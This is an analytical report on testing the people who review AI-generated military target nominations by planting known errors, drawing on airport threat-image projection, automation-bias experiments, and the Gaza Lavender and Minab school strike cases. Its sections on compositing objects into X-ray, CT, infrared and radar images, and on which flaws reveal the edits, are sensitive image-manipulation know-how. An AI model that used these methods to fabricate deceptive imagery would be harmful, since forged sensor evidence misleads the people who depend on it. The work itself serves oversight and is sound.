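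The IDF, Israel's military, rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly compatible. In both, software gathers the data before a person gets involved, but they differ in how much that person does.

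A later Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, found that vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours. Two people said that at the start of the war the military cut the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times reviewers had to confirm only that the target was male.

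Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's investigation when they conclude that the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. The investigation supports them on how long vetting usually took, but it also includes the male-only check, so very brief reviews probably did happen in some units at some times.

For test design, what a reviewer checks matters as much as how long the check takes. A reviewer who confirms only that the target is male will reject every woman the software nominates but approve every man it has confused with someone else. If most of the injected errors were women, that reviewer would have a very high catch rate. Testers need to know which checks reviewers usually make and include errors that those checks would miss.

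The Post's sources also described an error in the evidence itself. Hamas members used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the software could not tell coded conversations from ones about fruit. A mistranslated intercept like this would be a good variant of the outdated record, since neither changes the image.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Egypt Independent gives the Iranian state media figure of 168 children and 14 adults. The United States has not officially accepted responsibility, though Admiral Cooper of Central Command testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

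The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. Citing Bloomberg, The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that US military databases still listed the site as a Guard Corps facility.

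Most accounts accept that an old record was part of the cause. They disagree about why nobody caught it:

- Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably reflected a common human error in wartime.
- Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. Semafor adds that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones.
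- An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note because the military's systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises.
- Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were built into the target-development platform, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts.

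AI's role is also disputed. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that a Pentagon review, still unpublished in late October, lists reliance on Palantir's system as a contributing cause, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision, which could be true even if Maven recommended the site. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify an intelligence failure it did not create.

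These explanations could all be partly right, and an official quoted by Egypt Independent said that the failures went back years and involved several layers. But each one calls for a different test item. If the reviewers had only the old record, a copy of that nomination would be useless for scoring them, because nobody could have rejected it from that file. It would test whoever supplies the file. If the reviewers lacked the analyst's note, testers should plant a contradicting note that a single search would turn up and see who finds it. If officials clicked past warnings, the item should carry a visible notice that the record is old, and testers should count who approves it anyway.

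Since the strike, Central Command and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, which now flags anomalies and inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence. It still cannot correct the authoritative databases. The flags should help, but reviewers may start to assume that somebody has checked any record without a flag. Testers should therefore include some unflagged outdated records.

### How people judge a machine's suggestions

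Experiments give some idea of how often people would let such errors through. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They were worried about failures like those of the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification, which in 2003 contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they judged ten pictures, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change it. Some recommendations were wrong. The experimenters also told participants either that the adviser had undergone extensive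 testing or that testing was still under way.

Participants were more likely to switch when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested. Over-reliance on the AI also varied with people's background in the subject, in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little are the most overconfident.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis used only the easier pictures, in which all the distinguishing features were at least partly visible. Cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials, against 9 percent for the comparison group. The share who rejected a correct recommendation was almost the same, at 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the comparison group.

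Both sets of figures need interpretation before a tester can use them. Kahn and colleagues calculated theirs as a share of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, they estimated with a statistical model that about 8 percent of cadets and 18 percent of the public followed it. Even these figures are too low, because participants whose own first answer matched the wrong advice had nothing to switch and so were not counted as following it.

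The 44 percent probably overstates how much cadets distrusted good advice. Each cadet saw five easier pictures and got AI advice on about four in nine of them, or about 524 advised trials across the group. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a right answer may therefore count as having rejected right advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's own judgement. Testers in target review can avoid the problem by scoring only whether reviewers approve or reject each nomination.

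Still, cadets switched to wrong answers less than half as often as comparable civilians. Their training may explain this, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, or they may simply have been better at the task, since they got 77 percent of the practice pictures right and the public only 52 percent. A regression that controlled for practice scores still found a difference, which favours the first explanation. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when they believed the adviser was well tested (8.5 percent against 4.6), so the confidence the software displays beside a nomination will probably affect whether reviewers catch the error.

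In both experiments, participants committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, so they already had an answer of their own that they could keep. Target reviewers, by contrast, usually see the machine's answer first.

In the radar study by See and colleagues, people saw the machine's suggestions from the start. Twelve observers, none with operational radar experience, looked for the Scud launcher in 180 images, once with boxes from a detection program and once without. Every image contained the launcher, the compressor truck and a communications van. The program placed four boxes in each image. In a third of the images all four were on empty ground, in another third two marked the launcher and the truck, and in the rest three marked the three vehicles. Observers could switch the boxes off, and they could choose any object.

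Percentage of images in which observers found the launcher:

| | Open ground | Tree line | Scattered trees | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 95 | 80 | 63 | 79 |
| All four boxes wrong | 100 | 61 | 51 | 71 |
| Launcher and truck boxed | 95 | 91 | 53 | 80 |
| All three vehicles boxed | 86 | 96 | 82 | 88 |

Averaged over all the images, accuracy was 79 percent with and without the boxes, though the boxes made observers more confident. Wrong boxes did not reduce accuracy on open ground, where the vehicles were easy to see, but at the tree line accuracy fell from 80 to 61 percent. Boxing the truck as well as the launcher may have reduced accuracy among scattered trees, where observers did worse than with no boxes, perhaps because some picked the truck.

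See and colleagues compared results on the images in which the program missed every vehicle with the unaided average for all 180 images. Because the boxes came from a real program, the images it failed on may have been harder to begin with, and some of the drop from 79 to 71 percent may come from the images rather than the bad advice. Observers also always knew that a launcher was somewhere in the image, whereas a target reviewer has to decide whether a target is there at all.

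See and colleagues review earlier studies, most of which found that machine suggestions help if they are accurate enough. In a 1986 study, people found 67 percent of targets without help, 90 percent with a program that made one false alarm per image, and 67 percent with a program that made three. A 1996 experiment compared three ways of displaying a system's suggestions. Listing the three closest matches for an object gave the best results when the system was accurate and the worst when it was inaccurate.

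Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving the targeting software could therefore reduce the number of wrong nominations but make reviewers worse at catching those that remain, which is a reason to keep testing reviewers as the software improves.

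### What carries over from baggage

There is a fairly strong case for using the airport method to test whether reviewers catch errors they can see. In both jobs, people make many yes-or-no decisions on a screen about cases whose answers a tester can know in advance. Wrong boxes had a measurable effect on performance with only twelve observers, at least in cluttered scenes. Kahn and colleagues also sorted answers into four outcomes much like those that airports would use, although their definitions blurred two of them.

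The argument against injecting errors into target review is mostly that the evidence extends beyond a single image. A baggage officer finds nearly all the evidence in one image, sometimes shown from a couple of angles. A target nomination may come with video, intercepts, old photographs and a database entry, and the error may lie in any of them or in a contradiction between two. Building one convincing false record takes more work than adding a pistol to an X-ray of a handbag, because the other records have to fit. But the software can log which documents a reviewer opened, so testers could learn whether someone missed a contradiction or never looked for it.

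Time pressure varies far more in target review than at a checkpoint. The 20 seconds and the five hours reported from Gaza differ by a factor of 900. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces had struck 13,000 targets in Iran by the one-month mark, an average of more than 400 a day, and that former officials said the people behind the systems may be unable to keep up. A catch rate from a quiet week may be a poor guide to the first day of a war, so testers should record how long the queue was when each item appeared. A few seconds may matter little, though checking a building's history takes minutes. A 1991 study of ship identification, which See and colleagues also describe, gave people 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds and found no effect on accuracy.

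Several people may also have to approve one target. Before the Gaza war, the Post's sources said, a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate each target that analysts proposed for Israel's target bank. If an analyst misses 30 percent of wrong nominations and an officer independently misses 30 percent of those, 9 percent get through. If the officer simply trusts the analyst, 30 percent get through. The Post found that senior commanders could not see whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source, which would make independent checking harder. To measure how independent the approvers are, testers would have to let some test items pass the analyst and reach the next approver.

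A test library for target review would probably become outdated faster than an airport's and need regular additions from recent cases. Smugglers adapt to airport screening, but a bomb still needs explosive and a way to set it off. A decoy only has to resemble a real target on the other side's sensors, and its makers can change the design as soon as they learn what the software detects.

The most serious obstacle is that the right answer may be uncertain. An airport tester knows that an inserted image shows a pistol, but whether a man belongs to an armed group, or whether a warehouse holds weapons this week, may remain unclear even after a strike. Testers can avoid this problem by using only cases with a known answer, such as vehicles photographed on a test range, as the Air Force did in Florida, or buildings whose use someone has confirmed on the ground. But such tests leave out some of the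 hardest judgements reviewers make, including nearly all of those for which Israel used Lavender, so the airport method offers little for testing judgements about who a person is.

### A mix of 100 test items

A test set for reviewers who work mainly with imagery of vehicles and buildings might contain 50 items with an error and 50 without:

| Kind of error | Easy | Medium | Hard | Items with an error | Matched sound items |
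|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian object labelled military | 4 | 6 | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| Outdated record | 4 | 6 | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| Physical decoy | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Altered image | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Missed target | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 14 | 22 | 14 | 50 | 50 |

The weights are based on judgement. Mislabelled objects and outdated records get the most items because checking labels is the analyst's daily work and because the worst documented failure involved an old record. They are also the errors most likely to kill civilians, whereas striking a decoy usually just wastes a weapon. A military that has kept count of its own wrong nominations should base the weights on those counts instead.

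The Florida images suggest a scale of difficulty for a mislabelled vehicle. The compressor truck could stand on open ground in the easy items, beside a tree line in the medium ones and among scattered trees in the hard ones. The competing explanations of Minab suggest a similar scale for an outdated record. An easy item would show a warning that the record is years old, next to a recent photograph of a playground. A medium item would have no warning, but the file would include old and new photographs, with a wall and a separate entrance visible only in the new ones. In a hard item, the only evidence against the record would be an analyst's note or a school website that the reviewer has to look up.

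Testers should then check these guesses by giving the items to experienced reviewers who have plenty of time. An item is easy if nearly all of them reject it and hard if about half do. Testers should drop any item that nobody rejects, because it contains no usable clue.

Each sound item should resemble its wrong partner in everything except the error. The compressor truck's partner is a real launcher by the same tree line, and the school's partner is a building whose equally old record is still correct. Without these partners, a reviewer could reject every old record and score perfectly on that part of the test. The confidence shown beside the label should also be high for half of the wrong nominations and half of the sound ones, so that reviewers can't use it to tell them apart. A few sound items should also have a warning flag.

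Missed targets need a separate score, because a reviewer catches one by reporting something, and the eight matched scenes have nothing to report. That leaves 42 wrong nominations and 42 sound ones. A reviewer who rejects everything catches all 42 errors but is easy to spot, because they also reject all 42 sound nominations. Comparing the two rejection rates also reveals less extreme over-rejection. A reviewer who rejects 38 of the wrong nominations and 30 of the sound ones catches 90 percent of the errors but has a d′ of only 0.7. Another who rejects 32 and 4 catches 76 percent but has a d′ of 2.0, and is much better at telling wrong nominations from sound ones.

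The breakdown by kind of error can be more informative than either total. Suppose the second reviewer's 32 catches were 13 of the 14 mislabelled objects, all 14 decoys and altered images, and 5 of the 14 outdated records. That reviewer looks at pictures carefully but seldom checks the files, and would probably have approved the strike on the school.

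## Making test items realistic enough

A reviewer can reject a wrong nomination because the test image looks edited. If testers paste a truck into a drone image and its shadow points a different way from all the others, a reviewer who notices may reject the nomination without checking whether the truck is a missile launcher. The score will then include a catch that the reviewer might not have made on a real case. Test items can also look perfectly realistic and still be much easier to catch than real errors. Airport research covers both problems and suggests that the second distorts scores more.

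### Merging a threat into an X-ray image

An X-ray machine measures what share of the radiation gets through a bag at each point. Where two objects overlap, each lets through only a share of what reaches it, so the shares multiply. If a folded coat lets through 60 percent and a pistol lets through 10 percent, the two together let through 6 percent. This follows from the Beer-Lambert law:

share let through = e<sup>−μx</sup>

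Here x is the thickness of the material and μ is how strongly it absorbs X-rays. For two layers the exponents add, which means multiplying the shares.

Software can insert a threat by multiplying two images pixel by pixel. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (Rogers, Jaccard and colleagues, 2016) describes how researchers do this with scans of shipping containers. They divide the image of the threat by an estimate of the background behind it, then multiply the result into the image of another container. For example, if the container wall alone lets through 50 percent of the X-rays and the wall with a pistol lets through 5 percent, the pistol lets through 10 percent.

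The method leaves out scatter, radiation that bounces off one object and lands elsewhere in the image. The threat also needs to match the magnification and graininess of its surroundings. These problems seem manageable, at least for cargo. *Threat Image Projection (TIP) into X-ray images of cargo containers* reports no significant difference between real threat images and composed ones.

### Why three-dimensional scans are harder

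Airports increasingly use computed tomography (CT) scanners, which build a three-dimensional picture that the officer can rotate. In a flat X-ray, officers often cannot tell which of two objects lies on top. In a CT scan, they can see if an inserted bomb occupies the same space as a shoe, so the software has to place the bomb in empty space.

Wang, Megherbi and Breckon (2020), in *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, do this in four steps:

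1. The software cuts the threat out of its own scan and fades the uncertain edge, so that no sharp border remains.
2. It divides the bag's scan into the outside, the contents and the empty space. Each voxel, the three-dimensional version of a pixel, gets a cost: zero if it is empty, more if it holds something dense, and the maximum if it lies outside the bag.
3. It searches for the position and rotation with the lowest total cost. A penalty for height keeps the threat from floating. If no gap is big enough, the threat goes into a low-density area, which usually means clothes.
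4. It adds the streaks that metal causes.

The search in step 3 covers six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. The software starts with many random placements and repeatedly moves each one towards both its own best so far and the best so far among all of them.

Metal blocks so much radiation along some X-ray paths that the scanner has little left to measure, which leaves dark and bright streaks across the picture. Step 4 is necessary because a pistol without streaks would look wrong, and the pattern of streaks depends on the other metal in the bag. The software converts the bag's scan back into raw measurements, one for each X-ray path. It finds the paths that cross metal in the bag or the threat, moves each of their measurements a fifth of the way towards the highest one, and rebuilds the picture.

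Wang, Megherbi and Breckon rated 92 of 100 randomly chosen composed scans as good and 2 as bad. The other 6 had flaws that took more than two minutes to spot, such as a gun's magazine cutting into a mug. They graded the scans themselves, which is a weaker test than asking officers to tell composed scans from real ones. They also built an automatic quality score from 0 to 100, which averaged 83 for good scans and 46 for bad ones in a separate set of 150. The scores varied so much that a cutoff strict enough to remove the bad scans would also discard good ones.

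### What officers notice

In a 2022 study, Riz à Porta and colleagues interviewed nine officers about flaws in TIP images, then had 51 others rate 600 images from a European airport on seven-point scales. At least 12 officers rated each image. The researchers looked for two main artifacts. In a placement artifact, the threat seems to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In an alignment artifact, it lies at an odd angle, such as 45 degrees among neatly packed things. They also asked about unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it.

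Percentage of images that officers rated as flawed:

| | Threat in a bag | Threat on a tray of loose things | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement artifact | 3 | 37 | 17 |
| Alignment artifact | 6 | 25 | 15 |
| Either artifact | 7 | 45 | 24 |
| Unrealistic scenario | 3 | 56 | 26 |
| Artifact or unrealistic scenario | 8 | 65 | 34 |

Almost all the flaws were in where the software put the threat. No image's average rating indicated a wrong colour, size, resolution or edge. A tray with a wallet and a pair of shoes has far fewer places where a bomb could plausibly lie than a full suitcase does.

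The ratings can't rule out flaws that officers don't consciously notice. Officers also rarely see a real bomb on the screen, so they may not know what colour it should be.

In *Color impact on security screening*, Von Bastian, Schwaninger and Michel (2010) showed 12 officers bag images into which either a TIP system or training software had merged threats, with slightly different colours. Officers found more threats in the TIP images and were more confident about them. The researchers concluded that the training software was more realistic because its threats stood out less. But an image can also be unrealistically hard, so testers would need scans of bags with the same threats physically inside to settle which program was closer to reality.

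### Visible flaws and easy bags

In December 2025, Riz à Porta and colleagues published an experiment that measured how much these flaws affect detection. They used the same 600 images, each once with the threat and once without it. The 83 officers tested had not rated the images. Each searched 600 pictures, a quarter of which contained a threat, and double-clicked on anything suspicious. The task took 60 to 90 minutes, with a break after every 200 images. Officers at the airport had missed a quarter of the threat images used, although the real miss rate there was about 12 percent. The researchers included extra misses to detect small effects, and corrected for this in their results for the airport as a whole.

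Path analysis is a statistical method that estimates how strongly each factor affects the others along an assumed chain of causes. In one such analysis, the angle from which the threat appeared had the largest effect on the miss rate (standardised coefficient 0.50), followed by overlap with other items (0.30). Cluttered, dense bags made threats harder to find because they caused more overlap.

Poor alignment made threats easier to find (−0.16), while wrong placement had no detectable effect (−0.03). Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest that an odd angle catches an officer's eye before the officer has recognised the object, whereas the officer has to pick out a bomb before seeing that it passes through a shoe. They did not track eye movements, so this explanation remains untested.

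Alignment artifacts had a small effect on the airport's score. Images with an artifact scored on average 2.17 points higher on the alignment scale than images without one, and each point lowered the miss rate by about 3 percentage points. If the software aligned these images properly, officers' miss rate on them would be about 6.5 percentage points higher. About one image in six had an artifact, so the overall miss rate would rise by about 1.1 percentage points, from 11.7 to 12.8 percent.

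Leaving out simple bags had a much larger effect, lowering the detection rate by about 10 percentage points. It also removed most of the artifacts, which appeared in 24 percent of all images but only 6 percent of those with at least medium complexity. The path model suggests that most of the drop comes from difficulty and only a small part from the artifacts.

The comparison warrants some caution for two reasons. Riz à Porta and colleagues did not vary alignment or clutter experimentally, so their estimates depend on the assumed causal chain. The 10 points also count as distortion only if real smugglers would choose cluttered bags, which is likely for someone planning an attack but less likely for a passenger who forgot about a pocket knife.

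Even so, an unrepresentative mix of easy and hard bags distorted the score far more than visible flaws did. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting threats more often into bags of moderate or high complexity, which software can identify by measuring clutter and the share of dark pixels. They would still project some threats into simple bags and trays so that officers keep searching those too.

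In target review, the equivalent of the simple bag is a mislabelled truck parked alone on open ground. Suppose a reviewer catches 95 percent of such errors on open ground and 60 percent among trees. If 70 percent of the test items show open ground, the reviewer's measured catch rate is about 85 percent. If only 30 percent of real errors happen there, the true rate is about 71 percent. Testers can fix this by matching the library to the real mix of terrain, or by scoring each terrain separately and weighting the results by that mix.

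### How closely a test item must resemble the real thing

The injection studies described earlier disagree about whether artificial signals have to resemble real ones. Wilkinson's listeners detected more real tones even when the artificial ones had a different length. But an experiment with 82 university students suggests that resemblance helps. The students watched for signals for two hours, with a 2 percent probability of a real signal and an 8 percent probability of an artificial one, so about four in five signals were artificial. Some students got artificial signals identical to the real ones and others got distinctly different ones, with or without immediate feedback. Identical signals significantly increased the number of real signals that students detected, and the researchers concluded that close resemblance and immediate feedback could both improve detection.

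Realism may matter less if test items are only meant to keep reviewers alert, but it is essential for measuring how well they perform. A reviewer's catch rate on unrealistic items does not show how many real threats or errors they would catch.

### Editing camera, infrared and radar images

Testers can avoid most image editing in target review, because they can create many errors by changing a label or using an old record. They may still want to edit pictures when they have no photographs of a decoy, or when they want to move a vehicle from a test range to more varied terrain. The traces this editing leaves depend on the kind of sensor that took the picture.

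An object inserted into an ordinary camera image has to match the scene's lighting, with a shadow of the correct length and direction and colours that suit the weather. *Inverse Rendering Techniques for Physically Grounded Image Editing* (2020) describes software that estimates the lighting in a photograph and inserts objects to match it. Thirty people looked at pairs of pictures, one with a real object and one with its synthetic copy, and chose the more realistic. They chose the synthetic one in 34.1 percent of 232 pairs, while a perfect imitation would have reached 50 percent.

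In infrared images, brightness depends mostly on heat. *Dense Nested Attention Network for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2021) describes a way to insert targets into real infrared backgrounds, intended for training detection software. The program first identifies the type of scene, so that it does not put a ship in the sky. It then sets the brightness of the target with this ratio:

signal-to-clutter ratio = |average target brightness − average background brightness| ÷ spread of background brightness

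The spread is the standard deviation. If the background averages 100 with a spread of 10, a ratio of 4 requires a target that averages 140. Finally, the program blurs the target's edges, and a person removes pictures that still look bad. Testers could measure the same ratio on real vehicles and copy it. This would also keep them from making every inserted target too bright. An inserted image of a recently driven truck would still need to show a hot engine in the right place.

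Synthetic aperture radar builds images from radio echoes and works at night and through cloud. *Amplitude SAR Imagery Splicing Localization* (2022) points out that anyone can edit the common brightness-only version with software such as Photoshop. But the long chain of processing behind each radar image leaves a pattern in its texture. An area pasted from another image has a different pattern, and *An Overview on the Generation and Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Satellite Images* (2022) explains that a neural network can use this difference to map the pasted region.

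A reviewer might never see this pattern, but software that checks images for tampering could find it and expose the test. Testers with access to the raw radar signal could probably avoid this by adding the vehicle to the signal before processing it into an image. Wang, Megherbi and Breckon's software uses the same approach for metal streaks in CT scans.

Testers could also use an AI image generator to make the whole picture. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this with chest X-rays. Four radiologists recognised 56.1 percent of the AI images made from a text description and 34.0 percent of those made by altering a real X-ray. A real picture of the right kind of place is therefore the better starting point.

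A stronger objection to testing target reviewers with AI-generated pictures is that reviewers may learn to treat such pictures as harmless drills. An enemy can use generated pictures too, so a reviewer who rejects a nomination because the picture looks artificial may be doing the job well.

### Making the whole file agree

A target reviewer can check a picture against the rest of the file, and any mismatch can expose a composed case:

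| Evidence | What has to match | A mistake that exposes the test |
|---|---|---|
| Video | The object in every frame, from every angle as the aircraft circles | The truck slides slightly against the road |
| Second sensor | The same object in the same place | A launcher on camera but bare ground on radar |
| Location | Coordinates, terrain and nearby buildings | The map shows a lake |
| Time | Sun, season, weather and the aircraft's flight record | No aircraft was overhead that day |
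| Other records | Names, reference numbers and earlier reports on the site | The file cites a report that does not exist |

Video is probably the hardest to fake. Wang, Megherbi and Breckon report that one researcher tested inserting objects into security-camera footage and found that it did not help operators detect significant events. Wang and colleagues suggest that the method may not transfer easily from X-ray images to video.

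Changing a file's date can also create many contradictions. If testers present a real file from June as new in December, for example, the shadows in its images will be too short. At the latitude of Baghdad, the noon sun is about 80 degrees above the horizon in late June and about 34 degrees in late December, so a truck three metres tall casts a noon shadow of half a metre in June and 4.5 metres in December. A careful reviewer might notice the mismatch, and software that checks shadows against dates could detect it.

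The easiest way to keep a file consistent is to take a complete real file from the same season and change one thing, such as the label. Testers should write down which clue the reviewer is meant to find, then have a colleague who has not seen that note search the file for other contradictions. They can also ask reviewers to mark the evidence behind each rejection, as the officers did when they double-clicked on a suspicious object. A reviewer who rejects the school because a report number is missing, rather than because it has a playground, has found a flaw in the test instead of the planted error.

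### A blind sorting test

Before using a set of test items, testers can check whether people are able to tell them from real cases. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Collect 50 test items and 50 real nominations with a similar mix of sensors, terrain and difficulty. Both halves need the same share of wrong nominations, because otherwise the error itself would reveal which half a case came from. The wrong ones among the real cases have to be past mistakes that the military later confirmed.
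2. Recruit 12 experienced reviewers who will not take the live tests later, since sorting shows them the items.
3. Have them review the cases as usual, without mentioning the test items, and then ask whether anything seemed odd.
4. Tell them that half the cases are artificial. They then go through the cases again, one at a time on their normal screen, and label each one "test" or "real" with a short reason.

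Step 3 matters because people notice much less when nobody has warned them. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study in which 17 radiologists looked at real and AI-generated X-rays. Only 41 percent noticed the artificial ones unprompted. Once they knew some were artificial, they sorted them with an average accuracy of 75 percent. Step 4 is therefore a harsh test for reviewers who don't expect a test item, but a fair one for those who know a testing programme is running.

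Suppose the 12 reviewers in step 4 label 52 percent of the test items "test", but also 40 percent of the real ones. The 40 percent shows how often they say "test" without a good reason. If they either spot a genuine giveaway or guess, the share of test items that they recognise is:

(52 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40) = 20 percent

Testers can use the share of test items that reviewers recognise to calculate the error in the measured catch rate. If a reviewer would catch 70 percent of wrong nominations on their merits, but recognises 20 percent of the test items as tests and rejects all of those, the measured catch rate is 20 percent plus 70 percent of the remaining 80 percent. That comes to 76 percent, which is 6 points too high. If testers will accept an overstatement of at most 5 points, the recognised share must stay below about 17 percent (5 ÷ 30), so this set fails at 20 percent.

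The limit should be stricter if reviewers may be weaker. For a reviewer who would catch 50 percent of errors without recognising the tests, it is 10 percent. However, the calculation assumes the worst case. If half the test items are sound, as in the mix proposed earlier, a reviewer who recognises a test still has to work out whether to reject it.

Published sorting tests show how hard it is to get under such a limit with AI-generated pictures. The last column applies the same formula to their results:

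| Who sorted what | Artificial images called artificial | Real images called artificial | Estimated share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysts, photographs of people | 78% | 33% | 67% |
| Radiologists, X-rays generated from text | 56% | 8% | 52% |
| Radiologists, X-rays generated from a real X-ray | 34% | 8% | 29% |

The first row comes from *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 32 US government analysts who had unlimited time for each picture. The row shows one of the study's two groups before training. Thirty minutes of training on typical flaws, such as malformed text and waxy skin, raised overall accuracy from 72 to about 82 percent and d′ by 0.36. The analysts mainly became better at recognising real photographs as real. A set of test items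 that passes a sorting test can therefore fail it after reviewers take a short course, so testers should repeat the sorting test after such training.

The hypothetical set that failed can be repaired by removing the items with visible flaws. Each item received 12 verdicts. If reviewers guess "test" 40 percent of the time, an item would get ten or more "test" verdicts by chance only about three times in a thousand, so an item that reaches ten almost certainly has a visible flaw. Suppose five items did, with 55 "test" verdicts among them. Without these items, reviewers label about 48 percent of the test items "test", and the recognised share falls to about 13 percent. That is under the limit for a reviewer who catches 70 percent of errors, but still over it for one who catches 50 percent.

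The improvement is partly not real, because some of the five items may have got their high counts through luck. Testers should fix the flaws that reviewers described and test the repaired set on 12 new people. They should also check each sorter's accuracy, because a few people can recognise nearly everything even when the average is acceptable. In the RSNA study, accuracy on one set of images ranged from 58 to 92 percent.

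### Checking the difficulty

Test items can pass the sorting test and still be too easy, like the airport's pistols in nearly empty bags. Testers therefore also need to compare how reviewers perform on real and test cases while doing their normal job. *Comparison of ID performance using real and synthetic imagery* describes an experiment of this kind by the US Army's night-vision laboratory, in which trained observers identified targets in real thermal images and in simulated ones based on the same sensors.

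For target review, testers would mix past errors the military has confirmed with test items of the same kind. If reviewers reject 81 percent of the test items and 68 percent of the real errors, the test items are 13 points too easy, even if they look genuine. Testers could then replace some with harder ones or make the clues less obvious.

If there are too few confirmed errors for this, testers can at least compare the vehicles in the images. They gradually blur each image until observers can no longer identify the vehicle. If an inserted truck and a real truck in similar terrain become unidentifiable at about the same level of blur, they are about equally easy to identify. This method tests only the images, so it can't show whether an outdated record in a test file is as hard to catch as a real one.

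## Running the tests on a live system

Testers who have a realistic set of items still have to decide how often to show one, when to tell the reviewer it was a test, and what to do after a miss. Airports have worked out answers over two decades, some of which are set in law. But airports have never had to solve the hardest problem for target review, making sure no one fires a real weapon at a false target.

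### How often to test

The European Commission set out the EU's detailed rules on airport security in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015). The consolidated text at EUR-Lex (2023), the EU's legal database, requires that operators be able to set the percentage of test images but gives no figure. The Commission puts sensitive measures in a separate decision, which may set a required rate. Two later amendments, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), left the chapter on TIP unchanged.

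Researchers have published the rates that airports use. Schwaninger (2004), in *Increasing Efficiency in Airport Security Screening*, gave a lower range than later studies:

| Rate | Share of bags | Tests in 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Usual range, Schwaninger | 0.5–2% | 1–4 |
| Cabin bags, Hofer and Schwaninger | 2% | 4 |
| Hold bags, Hofer and Schwaninger | 3.3% | 7 |
| Usual range, Buser and colleagues | 1–4% | 2–8 |
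| Airport studied by Buser and colleagues | 2.9% | 6 |

Half of the hold-baggage tests were harmless bags, so only about 1.7 percent of the images contained a planted bomb.

In a cell that reviews 200 nominations a day, a 3 percent test rate adds about six tests. If five reviewers share the queue, each sees 40 real nominations and 1.2 tests a day. If half the tests are sound nominations with no planted error, as in the mix proposed earlier, a reviewer sees a planted error about every second day and none on 55 percent of days. Collecting 100 planted errors per reviewer, about the number of tests needed for an airport score, would take eight months.

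A rate of 5 percent would be a better starting point. It adds 10 or 11 tests a day, or about two per reviewer, and gives each reviewer 100 planted errors in under five months. That fits the EU's rule that airports evaluate every X-ray officer at the end of each six-month period. A much higher rate would bring results sooner, but it would make errors noticeably more common than in normal work, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common.

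Each test takes as long as a real review. At ten minutes per nomination, a 5 percent test rate takes up about an hour and three quarters of the cell's time a day. Review times reported from Gaza range from three minutes to five hours, so the daily total could be anywhere from half an hour to more than 50 hours. A cell with five-hour reviews can't run live tests at this rate.

The rate also determines how many items testers need. Under the EU rules, TIP systems that use combined images must reasonably ensure that an officer doesn't see the same image twice within 12 months. A reviewer who sees two tests a day would use up the 100-item set in about ten weeks and would need more than 500 items for a year. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10 percent of its images every year, while the published EU text requires only that libraries be up to date.

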